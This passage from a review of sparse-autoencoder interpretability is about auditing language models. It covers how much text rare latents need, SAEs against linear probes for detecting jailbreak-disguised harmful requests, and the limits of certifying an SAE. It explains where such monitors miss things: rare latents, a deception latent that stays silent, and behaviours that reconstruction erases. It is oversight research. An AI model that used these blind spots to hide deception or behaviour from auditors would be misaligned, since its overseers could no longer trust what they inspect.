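The noise estimate is rough because it comes from seven control scores, and the test covers one layer of one small model. But the submarine result makes sense given lifetime sparsity. A latent for submarines should not fire on a prompt about poetry, so an auditor who never raised military topics would probably have missed it. *AuditBench* also read its latents from 50 generic prompts, which may be one reason the latents helped so little.

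### How much text a rare latent needs

The cost of rarity is easy to calculate. If a latent has density p and the inputs are independent, the chance that it stays silent on all n of them is:

```
(1 − p)^n  ≈  e^(−p·n)
```

If a latent fires on a fraction p of inputs, an auditor needs about 3/p independently sampled inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. One firing rarely shows what a latent responds to, and collecting 20 with the same confidence takes about 28/p inputs.

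| Density | Inputs for one firing | Inputs for 20 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 28 million |

Densities as low as one in 100,000 are ordinary in large dictionaries, such as the largest in Gemma Scope 2.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so an auditor may need to search many more tokens to find a latent's activations. Suppose a latent has a density of one in a million tokens but fires 100 times in any 1,000-token document that activates it. If all documents are that length, only one in 100,000 activates the latent. The auditor needs about 300,000 documents, or 300 million tokens, to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

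The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from not seeing a latent fire. If a latent never fires on a million independent inputs, its density on that kind of text is probably below three in a million, but it could still fire up to 3,000 times on a billion such inputs.

Latents that are individually rare can matter a lot together. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, recorded which of an SAE's 131,072 latents Llama-3-8B activated on a sample of web text, and then checked new text for latents missing from that record:

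| Tokens in the sample | Latents never seen | New inputs that needed an unseen latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 million | 2.3% | 24.7% |
| 0.56 million | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1.12 million | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 2.24 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The smallest sample missed about 2,900 latents. If each of those fired on one token in a million, at least one would still fire in about a quarter of 100-token passages. An auditor who had labelled only the latents in the sample would often come across unlabelled ones.

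An auditor needs far less text if it is on the right topic, but choosing that text requires already suspecting what the topic is. If the submarine latent fires on one token in a million of general text but one in a hundred of military text, 300 tokens of military text will activate it as many times, on average, as three million tokens of general text.

### Detecting a known concept

When an auditor already knows what to look for, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples that takes a weighted sum of all the entries in the model's activation vector. Smith and colleagues compared the two on detecting harmful user requests. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

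The classifiers were trained on about 4,000 examples from Gemma 2 9B, including harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The hardest test used datasets and jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on this test. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and did well on similar data, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

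This result and similar ones elsewhere led the DeepMind team to deprioritise fundamental SAE research. Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. In his view, even a perfect dictionary might not yield sparse classifiers that generalise better than dense ones. One of the researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implies the SAE failed to find a useful concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is poor.

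In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result using 113 classification tasks, such as recognising names of basketball players. Classifiers built on SAE latents did not outperform those built on the model's own activations, even when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, conditions in which an SAE might have had an advantage.

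*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detecting a chosen concept and steering a model towards it. Its 500 concepts per layer come from the written explanations of latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for answers that contain the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently.

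| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes about nine tenths of the detection gap between the SAE and the linear probe. Most of the SAE's failure at detection therefore comes from explanations that don't match the inputs that activate the latent. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the automatic explanations, which tend to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. An auditor who searches a dictionary by its labels has the same problem, and one who has labelled examples could train a probe instead, which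 does slightly better.

Better selection of latents may also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), latents selected and labelled by a supervised procedure steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*. The paper also presents evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, so sparsity may matter more for interpreting a model than for controlling it.

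### Discovering an unknown concept

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't be used to find one that nobody has thought of. An SAE produces candidate concepts without needing labels, and a researcher can then search its latents for those that predict some outcome. For example, one study used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage.

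The same pattern appears in the DeepMind project. The SAE did worse than probes at detecting harmful requests, but it helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned that difference and scored well for the wrong reason. Smith and colleagues removed the difference before their main comparison, so the probes benefited from a discovery made with the SAE.

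Although SAEs are suited to discovery, other methods can do as well or better. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simple baselines matched SAEs at finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. Semantic search did well in the auditing game. In *AuditBench*, the agent also has to discover a behaviour it doesn't know in advance, and there SAEs helped little while varied prompting helped a lot. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, a reply to Marks says it is unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

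Marks sees more value in a task between discovery and detection, where the auditor knows the unwanted concept but has no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier predicted people's professions from biographies and relied on gender. Researchers removed this reliance by identifying gender-related latents and switching them off, without the labelled examples of gender that a linear probe would have needed. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so Marks is now less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases.

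### Why silence is weak evidence

An auditor cannot rule out that a model is representing deception just because no deception latent fires. A more specific latent may have absorbed the concept and fired instead, TopK may have dropped a response just below the cut-off, or the dictionary may have no latent for deception at all.

When an unreliable latent doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence that its concept is absent. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of texts, and its latent fires on half of those texts and on no others. If the latent fires, the concept is certainly present, but if it doesn't, the probability that the concept is present falls only from 10% to 5.3%. This example is optimistic because it assumes the auditor knows how often the latent misses the concept, which can't be measured without known examples of the concept.

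Even checking every latent at once can miss information the model represents, because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the reconstruction were significantly worse at recognising unfamiliar harmful requests than probes trained on the original activations. Some of what the model represented about harmful intent was therefore missing or distorted in the SAE's output, and an auditor could not recover it from the latents.

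### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a way to check how much of a model's predictive behaviour survives in an SAE. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure how well it predicts text. From this they derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

```
loss of the model  ≤  loss with the SAE inserted
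                      +  average change in loss due to reconstruction
                      +  Δ · η
                      +  a margin for sampling error
```

The inserted SAE may use only latents that appeared in an earlier sample of text. The term η is the share of new inputs that need some other latent, so the sample must be large to keep η small. Δ is the most the loss can change on any input, about 17 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. The limit is informative if it is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, which is also about 17 bits.

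At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, near the end of the model, the limit was 7.9 bits, compared with the model's own measured loss of 5.3. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 the limit stayed above 17 bits, and more test data could not have lowered it enough. With the SAE at layer 4, the model's top prediction matched the original less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same TopK rule with k = 64 to every SAE, whatever rule it was trained with, which may have made some SAEs look worse than they are. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

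Beating random guessing is a weak standard, and the certificate does not show whether the latents are readable or whether the model computes with them. It is also an average over ordinary web text, so it reveals little about rare behaviour. If an SAE erased a behaviour that appears on one input in a million, the average loss would change by at most 0.000017 bits.
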